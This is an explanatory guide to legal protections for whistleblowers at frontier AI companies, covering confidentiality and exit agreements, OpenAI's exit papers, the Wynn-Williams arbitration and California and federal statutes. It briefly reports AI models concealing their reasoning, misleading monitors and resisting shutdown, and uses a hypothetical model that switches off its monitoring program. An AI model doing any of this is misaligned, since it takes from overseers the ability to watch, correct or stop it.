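# Legal and advisory support for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies

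## What whistleblowing at an AI company involves

A whistleblower is someone with inside knowledge of an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger to a person or body able to act on it. At companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable at a given time), the report is often about safety. For example, a test may have shown that a model has a dangerous ability, or a safeguard that the company describes in public may not work. Most of these companies have their headquarters in California, so much of what happens to whistleblowers depends on American law, and Californian law in particular.

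An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or adviser with non-public knowledge of a company. An insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company, is a whistleblower. The report is a protected disclosure only if the law forbids the employer to punish the person for making it. Someone can therefore report a real danger and have no legal protection, because the report went to the wrong recipient or concerned something that no statute covers. A mistaken report is usually still protected. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces more than 20 whistleblower laws, generally counts a report as protected if the employee reasonably and in good faith believed that a violation had occurred or could occur.

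Retaliation is any harm that an employer imposes because of a disclosure. Dismissal is the obvious form, but OSHA's *Know Your Rights* counts any action that would dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern. Its examples include demotion, reduced pay, exclusion from meetings, false accusations of poor performance, blacklisting and threats to call the immigration authorities. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an anonymous employee who thought that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

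Wilson and colleagues distinguish three audiences for a report: the company, authorities and the public. Employees reach the company through internal channels, such as a hotline, a compliance officer or the board. They reach authorities, such as regulators, attorneys general or legislatures, through external channels. The public is everyone else, including newspapers and safety researchers at outside nonprofits. Legal protection is weakest for disclosure to the public. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) ask American lawmakers for much stronger rules on almost every point, but they advise against trying to protect public disclosure, arguing that this would be unprecedented in the US.

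### Why insiders know more than outsiders

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom appointed, concluded that AI developers have the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks. Much of that information concerns models that the public has never used. Companies use new models internally to write code, generate training data and test other models, sometimes long before release.

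*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what outsiders would need to know about developers' internal use of their models, such as how long the models run without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if a model can fool its monitors. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what developers must reveal about the deployments themselves.

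The share of AI companies' work that outsiders cannot see may grow. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release. Twenty interviews are weak support for a forecast, but there is already a case of the kind they expected. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported in November 2026 that some unreleased models had concealed how they reached their answers or had given human monitors misleading explanations. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Readers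 had no access to the models, so they could not check either side's account.

People can overrate what insiders know. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* treats their advantage as a head start on safety research, model capabilities and new algorithms. Outsiders catch up on much of this when companies publish research or release models. But whistleblowers typically report facts that companies have no plans to publish, such as a test that a team skipped or a warning that a manager overruled.

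Much of what worries staff breaks no law. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a company that releases a model despite internal tests showing that, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round its safeguards), the model gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. An employee who took those results to the government would have had no protection under California's general whistleblower statute unless the release violated some law or regulation. A breach of the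 company's own safety policy would not necessarily have been enough. SB 53 has since closed part of this gap.

### Why companies want secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. Training methods and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are expensive to produce and lose much of their commercial value once a rival has them. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company take a competitor's secrets by hiring an employee who knows them. Anthropic excluded model architectures even when it gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" in October 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

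The public partly shares the company's interest in security. Detailed disclosures could help criminals or foreign governments reproduce a dangerous ability, or help attackers evade safeguards. Executives also fear that their companies will become unmanageable, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* treats this fear as justified. Colleagues who expect their messages to end up in a newspaper will probably write less down and voice fewer doubts, which harms safety work as much as any other work.

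The open letter's signatories accepted that trade secrets need protection. Wilson and colleagues argue that this protection conflicts with whistleblowing less than companies suggest, because the finding that a model poses a substantial risk need not be a trade secret, even if the test method is, and an employee can show the evidence to a government office without showing it to a competitor. Their argument is persuasive for reports to authorities but offers little to someone who wants to go to the press.

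### What an employee has at stake

Most employees at frontier AI companies work at will. Under *Section 2922* of the California Labor Code (2024), either side may end a job of no fixed term by giving notice to the other. The employer need not give a reason, but some reasons are still unlawful. CalChamber's *May I fire someone based on at-will status?*, which advises employers, warns that at-will status alone does not protect them against a retaliation claim.

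To find unlawful retaliation, OSHA must determine that the employee engaged in protected activity, that the employer knew or suspected this, that the employer took an adverse action, and that the protected activity caused it. Causation is often hard to prove because it depends on the employer's motive, and an employer can usually point to some other failing by the employee. For example, after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in September 2026, they said it had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company blamed their handling of sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

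Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put the median total pay of an engineer at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. An employee who leaves before the shares vest may lose part of this equity. A court would probably let a wronged employee recover lost equity, but existing whistleblower statutes do not mention it explicitly.

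Employees have usually signed a confidentiality agreement, and some have signed contracts that forbid even criticizing the company. Staff without US citizenship, who make up a large part of the workforce, may also lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs. Ganz and Koch note that a dismissed employee who loses a visa may find it hard to file a retaliation claim and see it through.

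### One engineer's choices

A hypothetical safety engineer in San Francisco tests a model that her company already uses to write its own code. In a small fraction of her tests, the model switches off the program that monitors it. Her manager agrees that this is a fault and wants to fix it after the next release, but the engineer thinks that is too late. She has a work visa and a large block of unvested shares, and she cannot name a law that the company is breaking.

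A prospective whistleblower starts by reading her confidentiality agreement, the terms of her shares, and the company's whistleblowing policy, if it has one. Most insiders at frontier companies do not know whether theirs does, according to *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Karl Koch, founder of the nonprofit of that name (AIWI), which supports AI insiders. Reading the documents alone can mislead her, because courts sometimes refuse to enforce confidentiality agreements against legitimate whistleblowers. One employee surveyed by Wilson and colleagues said that reporting to the government would have breached such agreements. Meanwhile, she copies nothing to a private device, since that could give the company a separate reason to dismiss her.

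An employment lawyer with whistleblower experience can tell an employee which statutes fit her facts, and attorney-client privilege keeps the legal advice confidential. Federal trade-secret law also gives her immunity for disclosing a trade secret to a lawyer in confidence, but only if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If she cannot yet name a violation, she would do well to describe the problem in general terms and let the lawyer look for a relevant law before she shows any test records. Pro bono lawyers, whistleblower-support organisations and legal defence funds can help if she cannot afford the fees.

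**Checking the technical point.** She may be mistaken. Perhaps the monitor failed because of how she set up the test, and the model would never get the chance in ordinary use. She can ask colleagues, or independent technical experts if asking colleagues would expose her. She does not need to be certain. The usual legal standard is reasonable cause to believe, which a mistaken report can meet if a reasonable person with the same facts could have believed it. AIWI suggests that an insider first send experts a question that reveals nothing confidential, and seek legal advice only if the answer is worrying. That order suits people who are unsure whether they have a concern, but if the question makes no sense without confidential details, the lawyer should come first.

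**Reporting internally.** The company can repair the monitor this week, which no regulator can do. She can report to a more senior manager, a hotline, a compliance officer or the board, and her lawyer can read the report before she sends it. A written report also gives her a dated record of what the company knew, but it identifies her unless the channel is truly anonymous. The company pays her to find faults in monitors, so it could argue that her report was duty speech (a warning given as part of the job) and not whistleblowing. Ganz and Koch point out that state laws do not consistently protect duty speech.

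Many whistleblowers first raise their concerns inside the organisation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and found that half of the first reports were internal. By the last report, at least 83 percent had gone outside. Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. However, the cases come from lists of notable whistleblowers, and people rarely become notable for reporting a problem that their company quietly fixed, so the figures probably exaggerate how often internal reports fail. The shift from internal to external reporting is more credible than the exact percentages. In most of the AI and technology cases that AIWI has collected, people also raised the concern internally first and usually went outside after that failed.

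**Reporting to an authority.** If the company does nothing, her lawyer can help her choose between a regulator, the state attorney general and a member of Congress, and can contact them on her behalf. California's general whistleblower statute protects reports of legal violations to a government agency, and SB 53 adds protection for some reports of catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether either law covers a report about a faulty monitor. The official who receives her report may also be unable to judge it, which is why Ganz and Koch want the receiving agencies to have access to technical AI expertise.

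**Going public.** The trade-secret immunity for disclosures to lawyers and officials does not cover disclosures to newspapers, so she would risk a lawsuit as well as her job. In the experience of the reporter who wrote Transformer's article, whistleblowers mostly approach the press as a last resort, after raising the matter informally and then trying an official channel. But one AI employee in Wilson and colleagues' survey thought that anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent and significant concerns, and others have acted on that view. By April 2026, AIWI had documented 16 anonymous cases and six named ones. If she goes to the press, she needs a journalist experienced in protecting sources, and a lawyer's advice before she sends the first message. She will stay anonymous only until the company works out who could have known, which may not take long if five people saw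 her test results.

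## Contracts that keep employees silent

Employees of frontier AI companies usually sign a confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), when they join. It covers information, usually including test results, training methods and unreleased plans, and it still applies after the job ends. A former employee can still express opinions, such as that she has lost confidence in the company's leaders, but she may be unable to say which test results changed her mind.

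A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even when the criticism is true and relies only on public facts. Truth is a defence when a company sues for defamation, but generally not when it sues for breach of such an agreement. Companies often ask departing employees to sign one in return for severance pay. The First Amendment restricts the government, so it does not by itself stop a private employer from paying an employee to stay silent.

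Arbitration clauses send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury. They do not forbid speech, but hearings are usually closed, so colleagues and regulators may never learn of a dispute. Courts can overturn an arbitrator's decision only on narrow grounds. An employer can also use arbitration to enforce the other clauses quickly.

Share clauses make silence a condition of keeping equity. An employee who leaves early normally loses only unvested shares, which she does not yet own, but some clauses also let the company cancel vested shares, which are pay for work already done. A private company can also threaten the milder penalty of excluding critics from share sales, since employees can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale.

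According to pay figures that Ganz and Koch cite, an engineer at Anthropic earns roughly $245,000 to $317,000 in shares each year. If the company dismissed her halfway through a four-year grant and the share price had not moved, she would lose $490,000 to $635,000 in unvested shares, though a court might restore them if the dismissal was unlawful. If her contract also let the company cancel vested shares, she could lose the same amount again. These figures come from one company and would be higher if the share price had risen.

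### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI had a clause of the harsher kind until 2024. It became public because of Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on the company's governance and safety teams, working mainly on forecasting. In April 2024 he announced his resignation on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He had come to believe that OpenAI was neglecting safety to develop its models faster. He did not mention the papers the company had asked him to sign.

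According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, OpenAI's exit agreement permanently barred departing employees from criticizing the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms risked losing vested shares. OpenAI seems to have made this threat since 2017. Few outsiders knew because, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, everyone before Kokotajlo had signed and so could not talk about it.

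Kokotajlo refused, and on May 11 he confirmed in a LessWrong comment that the shares he had given up were about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets later valued the shares at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticize the company, although he was not yet sure what he would want to say. The confidentiality agreement from his first day still applied, so he was not entirely free to speak.

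On May 17 the journalist Kelsey Piper described the exit papers in Vox. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested shares. He apologised and said he had not known about the clause, but Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it. In a memo, OpenAI told former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed the exit papers.

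Kokotajlo kept his shares under that promise. If the memo was accurate, nobody else had lost shares either, but the threat of losing them had kept people quiet for years.

In the memo, OpenAI also promised to drop non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, unless the terms were mutual, meaning the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. A LessWrong post that AIWI cites estimated that more than 500 people may have signed the old papers, and only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. Others may have been released without saying so, since they have little reason to announce it, but outsiders cannot check.

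After the Vox article, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig approached Kokotajlo and went on to represent a group of insiders pro bono. On June 4 the group published the "Right to Warn" letter, which made four requests of AI companies:

- They should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested shares.
- They should create an anonymous way to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
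- They should support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise such concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
- They should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first request in May. The fourth goes much further, because it would let employees publish confidential material if they decided that the internal process had failed. OpenAI replied publicly that rigorous debate was crucial, but did not address the fourth request. One current and one former employee of Google's DeepMind unit signed, and Google did not respond to reporters.

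In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. According to Transformer, the concern was that the agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission first. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent such reports. Five senators wrote to Altman that month, asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms that could penalize employees for raising concerns. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley asked how many employees had requested to disclose information to federal authorities. It is still not publicly known whether the SEC acted on the complaint.

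### What the law makes void

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to "impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, counts as impeding. An agreement can break the rule even if it has not stopped anyone from contacting the SEC. In 2015 the SEC fined the contractor KBR $130,000 over a form that required witnesses in internal investigations to get the legal department's approval before discussing the investigation, although the agency knew of no one the form had stopped.

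The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid a $225,000 fine because its separation agreements required departing staff to give up any whistleblower award from the SEC. That is less than one engineer's annual shares in the example above, so the fine alone would hardly deter a frontier AI company.

The rule's main limitation is that it covers only reports to the SEC about possible securities violations. If the company of the hypothetical San Francisco safety engineer, whose tests showed a model switching off its monitor, had told investors that its monitoring was reliable, she could take the results to the SEC, and the company could not use her NDA to stop her. If the company had made no such claim to investors, she would probably have no securities violation to report. In either case, the rule would not protect her if she spoke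 to a newspaper.

Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), part of a 2016 federal law, people are immune from federal and state trade-secret claims when they disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official. The immunity also covers trade secrets included in a court filing made under seal. Because the official can be federal, state or local, the immunity covers many more recipients than the SEC rule.

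Employers must mention the immunity in any contract with an employee or contractor that governs confidential information. An employer that leaves it out can still sue that person under the 2016 law, but cannot recover its legal fees or the extra damages the law allows for willful theft.

The statute protects a disclosure only if it is made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation, and an employer can dispute that purpose. An employee of the insurer Unum took company documents and gave them to his lawyer. When Unum sued, a federal court in Massachusetts denied his early motion to dismiss in 2016 because it could not yet tell whether he had taken them only to report wrongdoing. An employee who copies more documents than she needs to report the violation makes it easier for the employer to argue that she had another purpose. The statute also does not excuse unlawful access to files.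 Its text covers liability under trade-secret law but does not mention breach of contract, so an employee cannot count on it if the company sues over her NDA.

**California's Silenced No More Act**, which has applied since 2022, voids terms in employment and separation agreements that would stop someone from disclosing "unlawful acts in the workplace". These include harassment, discrimination and any other conduct the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. Unlike the two federal rules, the Act protects disclosure to anyone, including a journalist. A separation agreement with a non-disparagement clause must state this exception. The employer must also tell the departing employee that she may consult a lawyer, and give her at least five business days to do so.

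The act lets employers keep severance amounts confidential and protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace. It therefore works well for an employee who wants to describe harassment by a manager, and much less well for one who wants to publish a worrying but lawful test result. The phrase "in the workplace" also fits the release of a dangerous model poorly.

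Two other California provisions add limited protections. Section 232.5 of the Labor Code bars employers from requiring silence about working conditions as a condition of employment. Section 1670.11 of the Civil Code voids any contract term that would prevent a person from testifying about alleged crimes or sexual harassment when a court, an agency or the legislature calls for the testimony.

Severance agreements can also violate federal labour law, which protects employees' right to organize. *Meta nondisclosure layoff pacts violated law, judge rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2024) reports that in July 2024 a National Labor Relations Board judge found that Meta broke the law in 2022 by requiring more than 7,000 departing employees to sign confidentiality and non-disparagement terms to receive severance pay. The judge considered the terms too broad. The law generally excludes supervisors and managers,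 and it concerns pay and working conditions more than dangers to the public.

Arbitration clauses are harder to escape. Congress made one clear exception in the Ending Forced Arbitration Act, which lets people who allege sexual harassment or assault go to court even if they agreed to arbitrate. The exception can be broad. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit* describes a November 2026 appeal ruling on former SpaceX employees who said the company had fired them for opposing harassment. Their retaliation claims were connected closely enough to the alleged harassment to keep the whole case out of arbitration, and they did not first have to show that the harassment claim was legally sound. An AI safety researcher whose complaint is unrelated to harassment cannot use this exception.

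### Meta's order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's director of global public policy, left in 2017 with a severance agreement that contained non-disparagement and arbitration clauses. At a 2026 hearing, Meta said that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payment (Eslinger, 2026, *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*).

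In March 2025 Wynn-Williams published *Careless People*, a memoir that accused Meta of targeting vulnerable teenage girls and of building censorship tools to please the Chinese government. Meta began arbitration and obtained an emergency order within two days of publication. Wynn-Williams did not attend the hearing. Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025) reported that the arbitrator told her to stop promoting the book and, as far as she could, to stop its further publication. Her publisher, Macmillan, argued that it had never agreed to arbitrate, and the order required nothing of it. The book stayed on sale and became a bestseller. Four weeks after the order, Wynn-Williams testified before a Senate subcommittee.

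The order has still had serious consequences for her. Meta claims $50,000 for each breach, according to the trade news site PPC Land. When she appeared at the Hay Festival in 2026, the organizers agreed not to sell the book, and she sat through her panel without speaking. Meta nevertheless asked the arbitrator for sanctions, arguing that appearing alongside its critics was itself a violation.

She sued in federal court in June 2026. Her lawyers made two main arguments in Selendy Gay's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). First, they argued that the order is an unconstitutional prior restraint (a ban on speech before any tribunal has found it unlawful) and that an arbitrator has no power to impose a restraint that a court could not. Second, they argued that her dispute relates to sexual harassment and so falls under the Ending Forced Arbitration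 Act. They added that Meta had publicly promised in 2018 to stop forcing harassment claims into arbitration.

On September 4 a judge sent her back to arbitration. *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judge found she had given up her right to challenge the order in court by taking full part in the arbitration for more than a year before suing. Because the ruling was about her delay, it is little guide to whether the order would have survived a prompt challenge. But it suggests that anyone who receives such an order should ask a lawyer about going to court before taking any further part in the arbitration.

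The order was still in force in early December 2026. When Wynn-Williams gave the Orwell Lecture in London on November 26, she had to avoid directly discussing her own book, according to Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*. The journalist Emily Maitlis wrote in *Emily Maitlis's diary* (2026) that their March 2025 interview was Wynn-Williams's first and last broadcast interview about the book. Wynn-Williams's case concerns a social media company and a bestselling memoir, but an AI company could use the same two clauses against a former safety researcher.

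### Exit agreements in 2026

Exit agreements are private, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies' own statements. OpenAI still maintains, as it announced in May 2024, that its standard exit papers contain no non-disparagement clause and that it does not cancel vested shares. Its policy on raising concerns, updated in January 2026, also says that employees may report to government agencies.

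Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since June 1. He added that people who had signed were free to say so and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scores companies on this point in its AI Safety Index. AIWI reports the results of the January 2026 edition:

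| Company | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 |
| OpenAI | 7 |
| Google | 7 |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | 0 |

Anthropic received full marks for stating explicitly that neither NDAs nor non-disparagement agreements can prevent whistleblowing about safety. Companies that received zeros have published no such assurance, but the scores don't show whether their contracts are harsh or ordinary. An employee at one of those companies has to rely on her own copy of the agreement and on the law.

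The law has changed less than the companies' statements have. AIWI quotes Lawfare as saying that OpenAI's promises did not change the law that had allowed it to propose terms that keep employees silent, and that any other frontier company could propose them too. SB 53 has since barred frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making certain reports of catastrophic risk. Senator Grassley's office says that restrictive severance agreements and NDAs still discourage AI employees from disclosing information to the federal government. Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would make such restrictions unenforceable.

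Until then, a former employee's protection depends largely on whether the company keeps its word. Wynn-Williams's lawyers say that Meta, too, had publicly committed not to enforce non-disparagement agreements. A former employee who wants to speak is safer with a signed release that names her agreement than with a chief executive's post on social media.

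## What general American law protects

No single federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers. The Institute for Law & AI describes a patchwork of federal statutes for particular industries and subjects, state statutes, and judge-made rules. Five statutes matter most for AI employees, although none mentions AI. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, warns that people fired for raising concerns about weak AI safeguards may sue under the California or New York statute.

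| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | What a winner can receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees of any employer | Violations of any statute, rule or regulation | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem | Damages, reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies, their subsidiaries and their contractors | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, and breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, managers, company investigators | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, other losses, legal fees |
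| Dodd-Frank Act | People who have reported to the SEC in writing | Possible securities violations | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, legal fees |
| False Claims Act | Employees, contractors and agents | Fraud on the federal government | A federal court, the government, the employer | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, other losses, legal fees |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, most individual contractors | Violations of law, and dangers to public health or safety | Managers, and public bodies (usually after telling the employer) | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages |

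### California's general statute

California's Section 1102.5 covers more staff at frontier AI companies than any other state law. Its current wording comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023). Employees need reasonable cause to believe that their information discloses a violation of law, and they can take it to a government agency without telling the company first. The statute also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity or whom the company suspects of having reported something. If an employee's spouse works for the same company, the company may not punish the spouse for the employee's report.

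The penalty for retaliation goes to the employee rather than the state, but it is at most $10,000 per violation. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), calls this meagre. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 in under eleven minutes. The real deterrent is a lawsuit, in which the employee can claim damages and the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

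Section 1102.5 does not protect an employee from action her employer takes against her for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. The federal immunity for giving trade secrets to officials in confidence protects her from liability under trade-secret law, but it does not expressly forbid the company from firing her. If she gives an agency a full description of how the company trains its models, the company can argue that it fired her for disclosing trade secrets and not for making the report.

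### Proving retaliation

In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, Justice Kruger (2022) explained for a unanimous California Supreme Court how an employee proves a claim under section 1102.5. Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint in Lowe's stores in Southern California. He said that in 2017 his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice, anonymously, to the company's ethics hotline, and told the supervisor he would not do it. PPG investigated and told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of evaluating Lawson. Some months later PPG fired Lawson, who had often missed his sales targets.

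A claim like his has four steps:

1. The employee made a protected disclosure. A complaint to an ethics hotline about cheating a customer can qualify, because the people who run the hotline can investigate it.
2. The employer took an adverse action, such as dismissal or demotion.
3. The disclosure was a contributing factor in that action. The employee must show that this is more likely than not, but it need not have been the only reason.
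4. If the employee proves all this, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This is a much higher standard than "more likely than not".

A federal trial judge had ruled against Lawson under an older test, which required him to prove that PPG's stated reason was a pretext. That is very hard for an employee with real faults, and Lawson's sales were poor. The California Supreme Court held that the older test does not apply, so an employee can win even if the employer's complaint about him was genuine and played a part in the decision. The court did not decide whether PPG had retaliated.

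The fourth step is likely to matter most in AI cases. If a company says it dismissed a safety researcher for mishandling confidential files, it has to show that it would have dismissed her for that alone. That will be hard if colleagues who did the same thing, but never complained about safety, kept their jobs.

SB 497 makes the third step easier. Since January 2024, if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of her protected activity, the law presumes retaliation and the employer has to rebut it. An engineer who makes a report on March 1 benefits from the presumption if the company dismisses her by May 30. If the company waits until July, she can still sue, but she has to prove the connection herself, perhaps with emails or a sudden change in her performance reviews.

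It is unclear how the presumption applies to whistleblowers, because the legislature put it in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, not in section 1102.5. Section 98.6 covers conduct described in the chapter that contains section 1102.5, so the presumption probably applies. National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* (2023) interprets the law this way. But an analysis of an early version of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023), tied the presumption only to section 98.6 and the state's Equal Pay Act. A whistleblower's lawyer would therefore be wise to bring the claim under both section 98.6 and section 1102.5.

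### Federal protection for reports of fraud

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other listed companies. According to OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, an employee must file a complaint with the Department of Labor within 180 days. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days of her filing, she can take the case to federal court and ask for a jury, even if her contract has an arbitration clause.

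According to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Protection Provision* (2018), a whistleblower need not name any law for her report to be protected, but the report must be specific enough for the company to investigate. For example, "the model switches off its monitor" describes a fault, but adding "and we have told investors that it can't" makes it a report of possible fraud.

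The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money but protects fewer people. It applies to both private and listed companies, but only protects someone who has already reported to the SEC. The Supreme Court confirmed this requirement in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), according to National Law Review. The SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* specifies that the report must be in writing. An engineer who tells only her manager and is fired the next day cannot get Dodd-Frank's double back pay by writing to the SEC afterwards.

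Under Dodd-Frank, a whistleblower whose tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can also receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. Awards have become harder to get. Debevoise puts the total for fiscal year 2025 at $60 million, a steep fall. Whistleblower Network News counted $88 million in awards to 25 people in fiscal 2026 by August, but found that the average award had reached a historic low.

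The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the federal government's behalf when someone defrauds it. The suit starts under seal, and the person who brings it generally keeps 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. The act also forbids retaliation against anyone who tries to stop such fraud, including by complaining internally. Unlike section 1102.5, it expressly protects contractors.

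### What stock listings change

Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for many years, but the companies that specialise in frontier AI were private until 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public on June 12 (Business Today, *Anthropic IPO*), and Anthropic followed on November 19 (The News International, *Anthropic stock drops after IPO as AI trade faces reality check*, 2026). OpenAI filed confidentially in June and should list by early 2027, according to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026).

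When a company lists its shares, its employees gain the protection of Sarbanes-Oxley. For employees in California, the main benefit is a way to avoid arbitration, because securities fraud already breaks federal law and section 1102.5 already protects reports of it. Employees in states with weak whistleblower laws gain much more. So do people who work for a listed company's contractors, because the Act bars contractors from punishing their own staff for reporting fraud by the listed company.

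A listed company also has to tell investors much more than a private one, so an insider has more statements to compare with what she knows. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes Anthropic's warning that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Business Today adds that the prospectus mentions models resisting shutdown and concealing information.

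Warnings like these can make a whistleblower's case harder, because a company that has told investors about a danger has not hidden it from them. However, a warning can itself mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet on this ground, because the company had left its general warnings about data security unchanged after discovering a privacy bug in its Google+ network. If an AI company warned that its models might one day evade monitoring when its staff had already seen one do so in ordinary use, an employee could reasonably suspect a securities violation.

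### Presenting a danger as a violation

Most of these statutes protect people who report violations of the law, so a lawyer will look for a law that covers the danger. For example, the lawyer for the San Francisco engineer whose model switched off its monitor could try three kinds of law.

A company's assurance to investors about its monitoring can violate securities law only if it is specific and important enough to affect an investor's decision. A line such as "safety is our priority" is probably too vague. According to Debevoise, SEC examiners are checking the accuracy of what firms say about AI. But under its current chairman, the SEC had brought only one AI-related fraud case by March 2026.

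Federal and California consumer-protection laws forbid deceptive advertising. If the company misled business customers by promising on its website that a separate program would stop the model's unsafe actions, the engineer could report the claim to the Federal Trade Commission or the state attorney general, and section 1102.5 would protect her. These consumer-protection laws would not apply if the company used the model only internally and had told customers nothing about it.

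A government contract may offer a third route. Suppose a federal agency bought the model on condition that the company test the monitor before each release, and the company certified tests it never ran. The engineer could report this under the False Claims Act. If the company is listed, Sarbanes-Oxley may protect the same report. OSHA gives the example of a defence contractor's employee who reported a colleague for billing the government for an inappropriate "Pen Pal" program with soldiers. The argument fails if the contract did not require the tests. It also weakens if officials knew about the missing tests and kept paying, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a false statement must matter to the government's decision to pay.

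All three routes depend on the company having lied or broken a promise. If it openly said, "This model sometimes switches off its monitor, and we are releasing it anyway", the engineer would have much less protection for reporting the same danger. She might rely on the common-law rule against dismissing people for reasons that violate public policy, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that even a lawyer often cannot predict whether a court will apply it.

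### The same facts in California and New York

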